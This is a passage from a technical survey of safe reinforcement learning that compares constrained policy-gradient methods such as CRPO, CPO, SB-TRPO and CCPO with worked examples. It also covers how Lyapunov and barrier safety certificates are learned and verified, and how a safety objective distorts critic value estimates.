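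Xu and colleagues also claimed a faster rate than min-max training. With neural-network policies, their bound on the violation shrinks as 1/√T, while a 2020 analysis by Ding and colleagues gave 1/T^(1/4) for a min-max method. CRPO has no rate advantage in the tabular setting, where the 2023 theorem for NPG-PD gives 1/√T for both reward and violation, and the occupancy-averaging method of Li and colleagues needs only about 1/ε iterations. The claim for neural networks rests on upper bounds for two particular algorithms, so it can't establish that min-max training is slower in general. CRPO's neural bound also has a term that shrinks only as the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that term takes a network about 256 times as wide.

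Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. They compared it with a min-max method whose multiplier step size they had tuned. Over ten runs, CRPO brought its costs within the limits faster and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The min-max method also ended within the limits, but during training it enforced them too strictly or too loosely and earned less reward, probably because its multiplier responded with a delay. CRPO's results changed little over a wide range of tolerances.

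### Gradient conflict

CRPO's reward steps take no account of the cost, and its cost steps take no account of the reward. A small step of size α along g_r changes the cost by about α⟨g_r, g_c⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. The gradients conflict if

⟨g_r, g_c⟩ > 0

because a step that improves the reward then raises the cost. Some papers define the safety gradient as −g_c, the direction that lowers the cost, so for them a negative inner product, or an angle above 90°, indicates conflict.

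Projection can remove the conflict. Subtracting from g_r its component along g_c gives

g_r⁺ = g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

which raises the reward and, to first order, leaves the cost unchanged. The same operation on −g_c gives a direction that lowers the cost and leaves the reward unchanged.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with reward gradient g_r = (1, 1) and cost gradient g_c = (1, 0). Per unit of step size, a CRPO reward step raises the reward by 2 and the cost by 1, and a cost step lowers both by 1. The projected directions are (0, 1) for the reward and (−0.5, 0.5) for the cost. A single step along their average, (−0.25, 0.75), raises the reward by 0.5 and lowers the cost by 0.25.

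### Soft switching

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these projections in a method called PCRPO, which replaces CRPO's single threshold with a band around the limit. When the cost is above the band, the update only lowers the cost, and when it is below the band, the update only raises the reward. Inside the band, PCRPO combines the two update directions, projecting them first if they conflict.

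The aim is to stop the policy from repeatedly crossing the limit, a problem engineers call chattering. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, measured the effect with ESPO, which uses PCRPO's three modes. They found that 99.4% of ESPO's steps optimized the reward at least in part, compared with 35.6% of CRPO's. They also prove that, with suitable weights, ESPO stays at or below the top of the band once it gets there.

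CRPO's low share of reward steps isn't necessarily wasteful. If its steps are proportional to the gradients, a best multiplier of about 1.8 would require this ratio of 64.4% cost steps to 35.6% reward steps. ESPO's 99.4% includes blended steps, which only partly optimize reward. Reward and cost after training are a better comparison, and ESPO did better than both CRPO and PCRPO on the simulated robot tasks that Gu and colleagues used.

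ESPO also collects more experience when the gradients conflict and less when they agree. It needed between 5.1 and 6.2 million samples on three tasks where CRPO and PCRPO used 8 million. Its convergence theorem gives the same 1/√T rates as CRPO's, but the theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from the run, while the practical version outputs the last policy.

When the gradients are parallel, as in the two-action example, both projected directions are zero, so PCRPO stops wherever it first enters the band. With a band from 0.28 to 0.32 and a logit step of 0.1, training stops at p = 0.310 if it starts from 0.5 and at p = 0.290 if it starts from 0.1. This avoids the chattering, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the width of the band.

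### Trust-region and projection updates

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit to each update before taking it. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, CPO looks for the parameter change Δ that solves

maximise ⟨g_r, Δ⟩ subject to J_c + ⟨g_c, Δ⟩ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ κ

The first constraint limits a linear estimate of the new policy's cost. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one. H approximates the Fisher information matrix, and κ sets the size of the trust region. A line search then shortens the step if more direct estimates of reward and cost don't support it.

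Suppose p is 0.2 in the two-action example and the trust region allows the logit to change by up to 1. If the logit changes by Δ, the estimated new cost is 0.2 + 0.16Δ, so CPO chooses Δ = 0.625 to bring the estimate to the limit of 0.3. The true cost curves upwards, so p ends over the limit at 0.318 unless the line search shortens the step. The next update moves p back to 0.3003. CPO therefore settles at the limit, whereas CRPO would keep crossing it.

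The straight-line estimate can be wrong in larger problems too, and data from the current policy can't give the exact cost of a new policy. So CPO's theory bounds the worst-case violation at each update, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but doesn't rule violations out.

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), a 2020 successor to CPO by Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues, splits the update in two. It takes an ordinary trust-region step on the reward, then moves to the nearest parameters that satisfy the straight-line estimate of the limit. With a single parameter, as in the two-action example, this gives the same result as CPO. With many parameters the results can differ, because CPO maximizes reward within the permitted region, while PCPO minimizes the distance from the reward step.

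CPO and PCPO often exceed the cost limit in practice. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, trained both on four navigation tasks. On one task, CPO earned the highest reward of any method, but its average cost of 28.05 was over the limit. On the other three, neither CPO nor PCPO stayed within the limit. Lim and Yoo attribute this partly to the conjugate-gradient iterations that both methods use to approximate the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

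### Stalling above the limit

If a policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back, CPO switches to a recovery step that only lowers the cost. CRPO takes a cost-only step whenever the policy fails its constraint test. When violations are hard to eliminate, training may consist almost entirely of cost steps, and the agent may learn little about the task.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows that recovery steps can also keep the agent stuck with a bad policy. In its example, the cost limit is zero, and the agent first decides whether to move to another room. One action there is safe and earns the reward, while the other may incur a cost. The best policy always moves and then takes the safe action. Training starts with a policy that sometimes takes the unsafe action, so moving more often would raise the cost. Recovery steps never raise the cost,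 so CPO never increases the probability of moving. If that probability starts at 50%, the final policy earns at most half the available reward.

Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction the trust region allows. It uses the rest of the step to raise the reward:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β × (largest possible reduction)

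Here π_k is the current policy, and π must stay inside the trust region. At β = 1 the method reduces to CPO with a cost limit of zero. For finite MDPs, Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates with β below 1 converge to the lowest achievable cost, and to the highest reward among policies with that cost.

The practical version computes one trust-region step for the reward and another for the cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mixture must achieve 75% of the cost step's reduction, or 1.5, so it is one-sixth reward step and five-sixths cost step. If the cost gradient isn't zero, a small enough mixed step always lowers the cost. The reward is guaranteed not to fall only if the cost step alone wouldn't reduce it, so the guarantee doesn't cover conflicting gradients.

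Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven simulated robot tasks, setting every method's cost limit to zero. The main results use returns measured over whole episodes instead of a critic. Each cell below gives the average reward, with the share of episodes without violations in brackets.

| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 2.4 (68%) | 860 (100%) |
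| CPO | 0.96 (99%) | −1.5 (86%) | 880 (100%) |
| Min-max TRPO | 13 (81%) | 0.11 (79%) | 160 (60%) |
| Min-max PPO | 8.7 (86%) | 2.8 (47%) | 890 (58%) |

CPO was about as safe as SB-TRPO on Car Circle and safer on Point Goal, but it learned little of either task. The two did equally well on Hopper, so CPO doesn't stall on every task. A cost limit of zero puts the min-max methods at a disadvantage, because the cost can never fall below it and the multiplier can only rise. The comparison didn't include CRPO or PCRPO, so it is better evidence for the criticism of recovery steps than for the criticism of switching. SB-TRPO has no setting for a positive limit, such as 25, and nearly a third of its episodes on Point Goal still had a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

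### Blending by distance from the limit

KFCPO, published in November 2025, removes the switch altogether. It gives the cost gradient the weight

w_c = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − md)))

and the reward gradient the weight 1 − w_c. Here C is the average cost per episode, m is a fraction between 0 and 1, and k sets how steeply the weight changes. With m = 0.8 and a limit of 25, the two weights are equal at a cost of 20, so the method begins to favour the cost before the policy reaches the limit.

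If the gradients conflict, KFCPO projects only the cost gradient and leaves the reward gradient unchanged, so the combined step can still raise the cost. In the two-action example, the projection removes the cost gradient entirely, so p keeps rising even above the limit, though by smaller and smaller steps. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that some opposition to the cost gradient can remain. They argue that the weights keep it small near the limit, but they give no convergence theorem.

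KFCPO nevertheless kept the average cost within the limit on all four navigation tasks, over three runs each. It was the only method to do so on the two tasks where agents had to press buttons. On the other two tasks, it earned 50.2% and 10.3% more reward than the best alternative that stayed within the limit. KFCPO also approximates the Fisher matrix differently and cancels updates that change the policy too much, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of blending.

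Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), from August 2026, aims directly at the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that if no policy with the highest unconstrained reward is feasible, the best feasible policy uses its whole cost allowance. Their update direction is

g_r⁺ − b (J_c − d) g_c / ‖g_c‖

where b is a positive constant. The first term raises the reward at constant cost, and the second moves the cost towards the limit from either side. In the two-action example the first term is zero and the second brings p to 0.3, without chattering if the steps are small.

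Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit if the gradients are exact and the cost gradient never vanishes. They bound the squared distance from the limit at order 1/√T, so the typical distance shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4). If the parameters converge, they reach a point where no small change that keeps the cost at the limit improves the reward to first order.

BSPG can do harm when the limit isn't binding. If the policy with the highest reward has a cost of 10 and the limit is 25, BSPG still pushes the cost up towards 25. This amounts to a negative multiplier, which min-max methods rule out.

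Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on one navigation task, where it earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and stayed closer to the limit. CRPO settled well below the limit on that task but had followed the limits almost exactly in the 2021 experiments, so how closely it follows a limit seems to depend on the task or the implementation.

### Improving both objectives at every step

A projected direction guarantees improvement only if the step is small enough, and how small could depend on the angle between the gradients. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) remove that dependence in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. When the gradients conflict, their method, CCPO, projects both and weights each by the length of the other, so that a long gradient can't dominate. They prove that one fixed step size then raises the reward and lowers the risk at every conflicting update,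 unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

The guaranteed improvement still scales with the square of the angle's sine, so at 170° it is about 3% of what the same formula gives at 90°. When the directions are almost opposite, CCPO uses only the risk gradient. In the two-action example, it would therefore reduce p to zero, which is right for a limit of zero but wastes reward at a limit of 0.3.

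CCPO has no cost limit. It minimises a risk score F between 0 and 1, which satisfies

F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) E[F(s′)]

where u(s) measures how unsafe state s is by itself. The exact score is zero only if the policy stays safe forever from s. Under a further assumption about the risk gradient, Hao and colleagues prove that training brings the risk close to its minimum in a finite number of steps and keeps it there. The proofs require exact gradients.

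This is a clearer guarantee than PCRPO's, although papers disagree about what the PCRPO paper proved. Hao and colleagues say it proved steady improvement in the sum of the two objectives, while Fan and colleagues say it proved convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PCRPO had no theoretical analysis, and offered their own theorem.

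In an emergency-braking simulation, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states, and its control cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its control cost was 39.44% above the optimum. On four navigation tasks, CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three and nearly the lowest on the fourth. With a car-like robot, 0.48% of CCPO's episodes had violations, against 11.88% of PCRPO's, and CCPO earned more reward. With a racing car, CCPO was safer than PCRPO but earned less reward, 13.86 against 15.24. The two methods differ in both their safety signals and how they combine gradients, and either difference could explain the results.

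### Staying safe throughout training

CRPO corrects a violation only after it has occurred, so some of the policies it tries are over the limit even late in training. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called RL-SGF that an engineer can stop at any time and still have a safe policy, with a chosen probability. Its step is proportional to

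(g_r − u g_c) / (1 + u)

where each update computes u ≥ 0 afresh from the two gradients and the current cost. At u = 0 this is a pure reward step, and as u grows it approaches a pure cost step, so CRPO's two moves are the extremes of a continuous range.

To find u, the method adds a quadratic term to CPO's linear estimate of the cost. The term is large enough to account for the true cost's greatest possible upward curvature, so with exact values, a safe policy always leads to another safe one. When these values are estimated, Mestres and colleagues prove that this still holds with the chosen probability if each update uses enough episodes, and that training converges to a neighbourhood of a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions.

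The method must start from a safe policy and can need a very large number of episodes. With costs of up to 1 per step, long episodes and γ = 0.99, its bound requires about 60,000 episodes per update just to estimate the total cost to within 1 with 95% confidence.

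## How are stability and barrier conditions trained together with the task?

The methods so far limit an expected total cost. An engineer who needs stability, or safety at every step, can instead train the policy to satisfy the inequality that defines a Lyapunov or barrier function. The amount by which the policy violates the inequality then replaces the cost in any of the three families of methods. Engineers rarely know a suitable function in advance, so they usually have to learn it together with the policy, and each depends on the other.

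### From a condition to a loss

To train a neural network L to act as a Lyapunov function, a program can sample transitions from s to s′ and minimise

E[ max(0, −L(s)) + max(0, L(s′) − L(s)) ] + L(s_target)²

Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. But setting L to zero everywhere, which is useless, also makes all three terms zero, because the loss penalises only negative and increasing values, while the definition requires positive and decreasing ones.

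Three papers rule this out in different ways. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, require L to fall at a minimum rate μ. No function can do this at the target, where L is already zero, so their training loss never quite reaches zero. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, add a penalty when L leaves the range between ‖s‖² and 2‖s‖², with the target at s = 0. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train a network that outputs a matrix M and define L(s) = sᵀ(MMᵀ + εI)s, which is at least ε‖s‖² whatever the network's weights.

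For a barrier function h, the corresponding loss is the average of max(0, (1 − α)h(s) − h(s′)). This loss also has a useless solution, h = 1 everywhere, which makes the loss zero but counts collisions as safe. Training therefore has to tie h to a measured quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

### Fixed weights

Gill and Constantiescu add the Lyapunov condition to PPO by penalising the advantage:

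A_β = A − β max(0, ΔL + μ)

where ΔL is the rate of change of L over the step and β is a fixed weight. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.5, L rises at a rate of 0.2, and μ is 0.1. With β = 1 the penalised advantage is 0.2, so the action still becomes more likely. With β = 2 it is −0.1, so the action becomes less likely. If L falls fast enough, the penalty is zero and the policy follows the reward alone.

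They also wanted to reuse stored transitions, many of which come from older policies. An ordinary L(s) can't be trained correctly on these transitions, because whether L falls depends on the policy that chose the action. Their L therefore takes the action as an input, as Q does. The loss compares L(s, a) for the stored action with L(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in the next state.

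On a simulated pendulum, the off-policy version earned the highest reward of five methods over ten runs and learned fastest. On a simulated quadrotor, the PPO version reached about the same reward as an earlier Lyapunov method, POLYC, in fewer steps. Gill and Constantiescu tuned β and μ by hand. They acknowledge that they have no stability theory for the method and haven't analysed the remaining bias from using old data.

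The benefit was much smaller in a flight-control study by Li and van Kampen (2025), *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*. One agent controls an aircraft's angle of attack by requesting a pitch rate, and a second agent moves the control surface to produce that rate. Li and van Kampen derived the Lyapunov term from a Lagrangian but set its weight by hand, at 500 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second. The term slightly improved angle-of-attack tracking between 5 and 10 seconds and only marginally improved how fast the Lyapunov candidate fell. The second agent's tracking error became smaller and smoother, but the pitch rates it had to follow differed slightly between the runs with and without the term.

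Li and van Kampen give two reasons for the weak effect. One is that the first agent also had a penalty on abrupt changes of action, which discouraged some actions that would have reduced the Lyapunov candidate faster. The other is that the gradient of the Lyapunov term becomes very small as the tracking error approaches zero, so changing the weight has little effect there, while too large a weight can push the policy past the optimum.

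The choice of candidate may also be a reason. They used the critic's output, which the actor was already minimising as its estimate of future cost, so the extra term mostly gave that estimate more weight. They also show that zero tracking error isn't an equilibrium of their system, because the reference angle keeps moving and soon creates an error even if there was none at the start. No candidate that is zero only at zero error can therefore fall at every step.

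MSACL uses longer stretches of experience. It aims for exponential stability, where L falls by at least 15% per step, so after k steps it should be at most 0.85^k times its starting value. Before training L on a pair of states k steps apart, the program checks whether the distance from the target has shrunk enough:

‖s_{t+k}‖ ≤ √2 × 0.85^(k/2) × ‖s_t‖

After ten steps, the system must be no more than 63% of its original distance from the origin. If it is farther away, no function between ‖s‖² and 2‖s‖² could have fallen at the required rate, so the loss trains the Lyapunov function L to reflect the failure instead of a false decrease. If the system meets the limit, the loss trains L to fall at that rate.

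The policy is trained to maximise its usual objective plus a stability term, which is the average of 0.85^k L(s_t) − L(s_{t+k}) over different values of k. The stability term's weight is in effect fixed at 1, so the balance between the two depends on how the rewards and L are scaled. Multiplying every reward by 10 would make the stability term a tenth as important.

Zhang and colleagues tested MSACL on six simulated tasks, using the best of five trained policies for each method. On quadrotor tracking, all 100 of MSACL's test runs came within 0.01 of the reference, and no other method had any runs that close. On the pendulum, 98% of MSACL's runs reached the target, against 78% for the next best method. The length of the experience windows strongly affected the results. With 5-step windows, no quadrotor run came within 0.2 of the reference, while with 15-step windows every run came within 0.01.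 Testing only the best of five policies does not show how often training fails. Zhang and colleagues also state that MSACL has no formal stability guarantee.

### A multiplier for each state

In a min-max method, a single multiplier responds to the average violation, so a large margin in one state can hide a failure in another. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, give each state its own multiplier, λ(s), which a neural network computes. Their safety index φ is negative or zero in safe states and positive in dangerous ones, so it plays the role of −h. The condition for every state is g(s) < 0, where

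g(s) = φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0)

From a dangerous state, φ must fall by more than η or drop below zero. From a safe state, the next state must also be safe.

The policy maximises the average of V(s) − λ(s)g(s), while λ(s) rises where g(s) is positive and falls towards zero where g(s) is negative. At the solution, λ(s)g(s) = 0 in every state where some action can satisfy the condition. Where no action can, λ(s) would grow without limit, so Ma and colleagues cap it at λ_max. Once the multipliers have settled, the states at the cap are those where no action can satisfy the condition set by φ.

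Because g can be negative, λ(s) can fall again, unlike a multiplier trained on the clipped loss max(0, g) with a limit of zero.

State-dependent multipliers can also make oscillation worse. Suppose many states each contain a copy of the two-action example, and training updates each multiplier in proportion to how often the agent visits its state. In a state with 1% of the visits, λ(s) changes at a hundredth of full speed, while a natural-gradient policy step is as large there as in any other state. In the earlier example, that difference in speed made the probability of the risky action swing between almost 0 and almost 1.

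An augmented Lagrangian can damp these swings at each state because its effective weight, λ(s) + ρg(s), changes as soon as g(s) does, even where λ(s) changes slowly. With ρ = 1 and λ(s) moving at a hundredth of the policy's speed, the oscillation near the solution disappears.

When a neural network represents the multipliers instead of a table, raising λ in one state also changes it in similar states. This helps with states the agent hasn't visited, but it can cause errors where the correct multiplier changes abruptly. For example, if a car can just stop in time from one state but not from a neighbouring one, the correct multiplier can jump from a small value to the cap between them, and a smooth network may blur that boundary.

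### Learning the certificate at a fourth speed

The car also shows why the safety index needs training. Suppose φ is the minimum safe distance minus the actual distance. A car 5 metres outside the minimum distance has φ = −5, which counts as safe. If it is approaching at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid coming too close.

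Ma and colleagues therefore use

φ(s) = σ + d_min^n − d^n − kv

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the minimum safe distance, and v is the rate at which d changes, which is negative during an approach. Training adjusts σ, n and k. With σ = 0, n = 1 and k = 1, the car has φ = −5 + 30 = 25 and now counts as dangerous.

The algorithm adjusts these three numbers to reduce the average of λ(s)g(s). States at the cap dominate this average, so the updates mainly remove impossible requirements. Ma and colleagues prove that, once the policy and the multipliers are optimal for the current φ, this objective equals λ_max times the average clipped violation, plus the expected reward, which they treat as a constant. This is an approximation, because changing φ also changes which policy is best, but it is reasonable when λ_max is large. They contrast their method with earlier work that combined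 the certificate and policy losses in a weighted sum or updated them in turn. They consider those approaches intuitive but lacking in theory.

Training then involves four quantities that settle in order:

1. The critic learns the value of the current policy.
2. The policy adapts to the current multipliers and safety index.
3. The multiplier network adapts to the current safety index.
4. The safety index changes slowest.

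The certificate is updated most slowly because its update is only meaningful if a high multiplier marks a state where the condition is impossible to meet, rather than one where the policy hasn't yet learned the right action. If the step sizes are powers of the iteration number, the usual theoretical conditions require exponents between −0.5 and −1, which leaves little room to separate the four speeds. With evenly spaced exponents such as −0.55, −0.7, −0.85 and −1, each quantity is only about eight times slower than the one before it after a million iterations.

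The convergence theorem covers the last three quantities and assumes the critic is already correct. It also assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded states and actions, smooth networks, properly separated step sizes, and a cap on the multipliers that is higher than any finite optimal multiplier. Under these assumptions, training converges almost surely to a local optimum, but the certificate's loss may still be above zero there, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a valid certificate.

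The method was the only one to learn a policy with no violations in every Safety Gym environment tested. CPO and two min-max methods, with their cost limits set to zero, didn't learn a violation-free policy in any of the environments. A hand-designed safety index did well around small obstacles but not around large ones. The learned index reduced the reward on tasks where the robot had to reach a goal.

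Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, try to recover some of that reward. A safety index with needlessly high values declares too many states dangerous, and the robot then avoids gaps it could safely pass through. Their method, SafeMR, uses a slightly different index, (σ + d_min)^n − d^n − kv, and adds a penalty of

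a(σ + d_min)^n + bk

to the certificate's loss, where a and b are fixed weights. The penalty keeps the index no higher than it needs to be. The certificate now has a fixed weighted sum of its own, inside a min-max method.

On four Safety Gym tasks, SafeMR earned 8% to 61% more reward than the best alternative without violations. On an aircraft-avoidance task, it declared a smaller region unsafe than the 2021 method while still covering all the truly unsafe states. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence analysis doesn't carry over, because the penalty still affects the certificate even when no violations remain.

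### Adding a filter to the trained policy

Cirrincione and Fagiolini combine min-max training with a filter that corrects unsafe actions during operation. Their policy adds a learned torque to a standard adaptive controller for robot arms. The condition is that L falls at a relative rate of at least α:

dL/dt + αL ≤ 0

For a robot arm, dL/dt = a + b·τ, where τ is the vector of torques and a and b depend on the state. The condition is therefore a single linear inequality in τ. If b·τ exceeds its limit by e for the proposed torque, the filter subtracts (e/‖b‖²)b from that torque, the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If b is zero, torque has no immediate effect on L, and the condition holds only if L is already falling fast enough.

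They reverse part of the order that Ma and colleagues used. The policy updates fastest, the certificate next and the multiplier slowest. The multiplier is a single number that limits the average violation, so it doesn't have to identify impossible states for the certificate. The limit is generous, at 1.5 times the 75th percentile of the violations under the standard controller, so the filter has to enforce the strict condition.

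The table gives the tracking error in radians for a simulated two-joint arm carrying different payloads, with the standard controller's error in brackets.

| Payload | Normal friction | Fivefold friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 22.10 (0.50) | 0.58 (0.47) |
| 0.4 kg | 0.19 (0.42) | 0.21 (0.41) |
| 0.6 kg | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.39 (0.45) |
| 0.8 kg | 0.64 (0.52) | 0.65 (0.47) |
| 1.5 kg | 0.88 (0.69) | 0.86 (0.65) |

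The learned controller did much better near 0.4 kg, which Cirrincione and Fagiolini say is the centre of its training distribution, and usually did worse elsewhere. They attribute much of the failure at 0 kg to the filter. Where b is close to zero, dividing by ‖b‖² turns a tiny violation into a huge torque.

A separate test at 0.4 kg and normal friction isolated the certificate's contribution. Compared with the standard controller, the error was 5% lower with the textbook Lyapunov function in the filter and 41% lower with the learned one. Both versions left out the safety margin that the stability theorem requires when the model of the arm is imperfect. With a margin, the error was 6% higher than the standard controller's. The theoretical margin could be very large because it is the model's error multiplied by the steepest slope of L, which has an upper bound of about 600. At that slope,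 a model error of 0.01 would need a margin of 6.

The convergence theorem for this training scheme doesn't cover the stored experience, delayed critic copies or automatic entropy adjustment that the program uses. It also doesn't cover five practical safeguards, and training failed within 10 to 40 episodes when any one of them was left out.

On a seven-joint arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini found that the certificate and policy can each keep the other from changing. The certificate fits the behaviour in its training data, and the filter then blocks actions that depart from it. When they resumed training from an earlier certificate and policy, the filter intervened about 70% of the time under all nine rewards they tried. Training from scratch reduced this to 36%. They recommend retraining the certificate whenever the task or the reward changes.

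### Switching and projection with a barrier function

In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) show that CRPO's switching rule also works with barrier conditions. Their method, DGPPO, trains teams of robots that each observe only nearby robots and obstacles.

DGPPO obtains its barrier function from the current policy. Let B(s) be the worst value that a danger measure will reach if the robots start in s and follow that policy, with positive values marking danger. For example, if the closest a robot will get is half a metre beyond its minimum distance, B can be −0.5. As the robots move, the set of future states shrinks, so B can't rise. In a deterministic system, the current policy therefore satisfies the barrier condition for its own B wherever B is negative or zero. A critic can learn B by policy evaluation, without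 a separate certificate loss. But B changes whenever the policy changes, and the learned version contains errors.

The barrier condition is C ≤ 0, where C = B(s′) − (1 − α)B(s). Requiring this only on average would still allow violations. If C is 1 in half the states and −1 in the other half, the average is zero even though half the states violate the condition. DGPPO therefore uses the average of max(0, C), which is 0.5 in this case and reaches zero only if violations have probability zero.

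Zhang and colleagues use CRPO's rule instead of min-max training, mainly because it is simple. They also cite earlier reports that min-max training is unstable when the limit is zero, as it is here. With thousands of sampled states, however, a single violation triggers a safety step, which discards the task information from all the other states. Without changes to the rule, nearly every update could become a safety step.

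DGPPO keeps that information by projecting the task gradient to be orthogonal to the gradients of the violated constraints. An exact projection needs a separate gradient for every constraint, so DGPPO uses an approximation that takes less computation, which the paper justifies under assumptions about how the policy's parameters are arranged. In tests across three simulators, with the same settings throughout, DGPPO had safety rates near 100%, matching the most cautious alternatives, and performed the task as well as methods that ignored safety.

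### Why a low loss is not a proof

Training checks a certificate's conditions only in the states it samples, so the conditions may fail elsewhere in the region. Suppose a joint moves according to s_{t+1} = 0.9s_t, except that friction makes it stick between 0.500 and 0.501. If L(s) = s² is required to fall by at least 10% per step, the condition holds everywhere between −1 and 1 except in the sticking interval and at the target.

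That interval makes up 0.05% of the region, so 1,000 uniformly chosen samples have about a 61% chance of missing it entirely. Even with unlimited samples, the average violation is only about 0.00001. Yet the joint gets stuck from about 0.5% of starting positions, ten times the share that violates the condition, because trajectories that start elsewhere enter the interval.

Stored experience makes the problem worse because it contains few states that only a future policy would visit. Cirrincione and Fagiolini draw half of their certificate samples from stored experience, a third uniformly from the operating region, and a sixth from a search for the largest violations. This mix finds more failures but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

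A proof from finitely many samples needs an assumption about the states in between. Let G(s) = L(s′) − L(s), and suppose G changes by at most K per unit of distance. If every state in the region lies within ε of some tested state s_i, then

G(s) ≤ max_i G(s_i) + Kε

everywhere in the region. So if L falls by more than Kε at every tested state, it falls everywhere. The clipped training loss isn't enough for this check, because it is zero whether L falls by a wide margin or hardly at all. The sticking joint also violates the smoothness assumption, since its motion changes abruptly at the edges of the interval.

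The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten test values per variable, a two-variable system needs 100 tests, the two-joint arm's ten variables need 10 billion, and the seven-joint arm's 35 variables need 10³⁵. The check also fails close to the target, where L can barely decrease any further, so it can show only that the system reaches a small neighbourhood of the target.

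Cirrincione and Fagiolini also state that, for random samples, the worst violation is at most the average sampled violation plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. This bound can't hold in general, because if the violation varies between states, its average is lower than its maximum, and more samples don't close the gap. They also describe the bound's rate as vacuous above ten dimensions.

"Almost Lyapunov" conditions relax the requirement instead. Gill and Constantiescu cite a 2020 result by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, which they describe as certifying stability despite a small number of bounded violations near the target. A trajectory may gain a little in L while it crosses a small bad region, provided it loses more outside it. The trajectory must therefore leave the region, which the sticking joint never does. An engineer must also bound the size of the bad regions, including any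 that the samples missed. In the pendulum experiment, the learned function violated the decrease condition at a few points along simulated trajectories, fewer than the functions from two other methods did. Gill and Constantiescu did not verify that the relaxed conditions hold.

Certificates with only a few parameters allow stronger checks. Zheng and colleagues tested three learned sets of σ, n and k against a feasibility formula from earlier work, and all three passed. For a simple collision-avoidance task, Ma and colleagues numerically computed the largest set of states from which a collision can be avoided. In the two-dimensional slices they examined, every state that their learned index classified as safe was inside that set. A collision can therefore be avoided from each of those states, but the trained policy may not choose the actions that avoid it.

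## How does the safety objective distort value estimates?

Most of the methods above learn from a critic, whose estimates of long-run reward and cost determine which actions become more likely. A safety objective changes both what the critic learns and how the policy uses its estimates. Both changes can cause errors or enlarge those already present in ordinary reinforcement learning. The term "value-estimation interference" covers all these errors.

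Errors in the cost estimate can do more harm than errors in the reward estimate. Wu, Tang and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a reward estimate can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as it ranks the actions correctly. But a min-max method also compares its estimate of the total cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

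### The moving target of a combined critic

A combined critic, like the one in RCPO, learns the value of the penalised reward, V_r(s) − λV_c(s). Every change in λ shifts this target, even if the policy stays the same.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of up to 1 per step, V_c can be as high as 100. Raising λ by 0.1 then lowers the target by up to 10. The worst case is a state that the agent never leaves and that costs 1 at every step. If the critic's learning rate is 0.1, each temporal-difference update multiplies its error by

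1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.999

because the target itself contains 99% of the critic's error. After 1,000 updates, about 36.8% of the error remains. If λ rises by 0.1 after every 1,000 critic updates, the error e just before each rise settles where

e = 0.368 × (e + 10)

which gives e ≈ 5.8. Immediately after the next rise the error is 15.8. So a critic that makes 1,000 updates for each multiplier update can still lag well behind. With 10,000 updates, the remaining error would be below 0.001.

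In this state, an error of 5.8 equals the error from using a λ that is 0.058 out of date. The lag is much smaller where costs are rare. A policy that spreads a cost of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps has a V_c of about 2.5 and a lag of about 0.15. Real critics differ from this calculation because one update to a neural network changes the estimates for many states, and multi-step targets carry information back faster.

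Even a short delay in updating the critic can make the oscillation worse. In the two-action example, separate critics can learn the risky action's reward and cost once, so the policy then always uses the exact score, 1 − λ. A combined critic has to relearn the score whenever λ changes. If it learns ten times as fast as the policy and the multiplier, the closed loops become outward spirals that grow by about 15% per loop near the solution.

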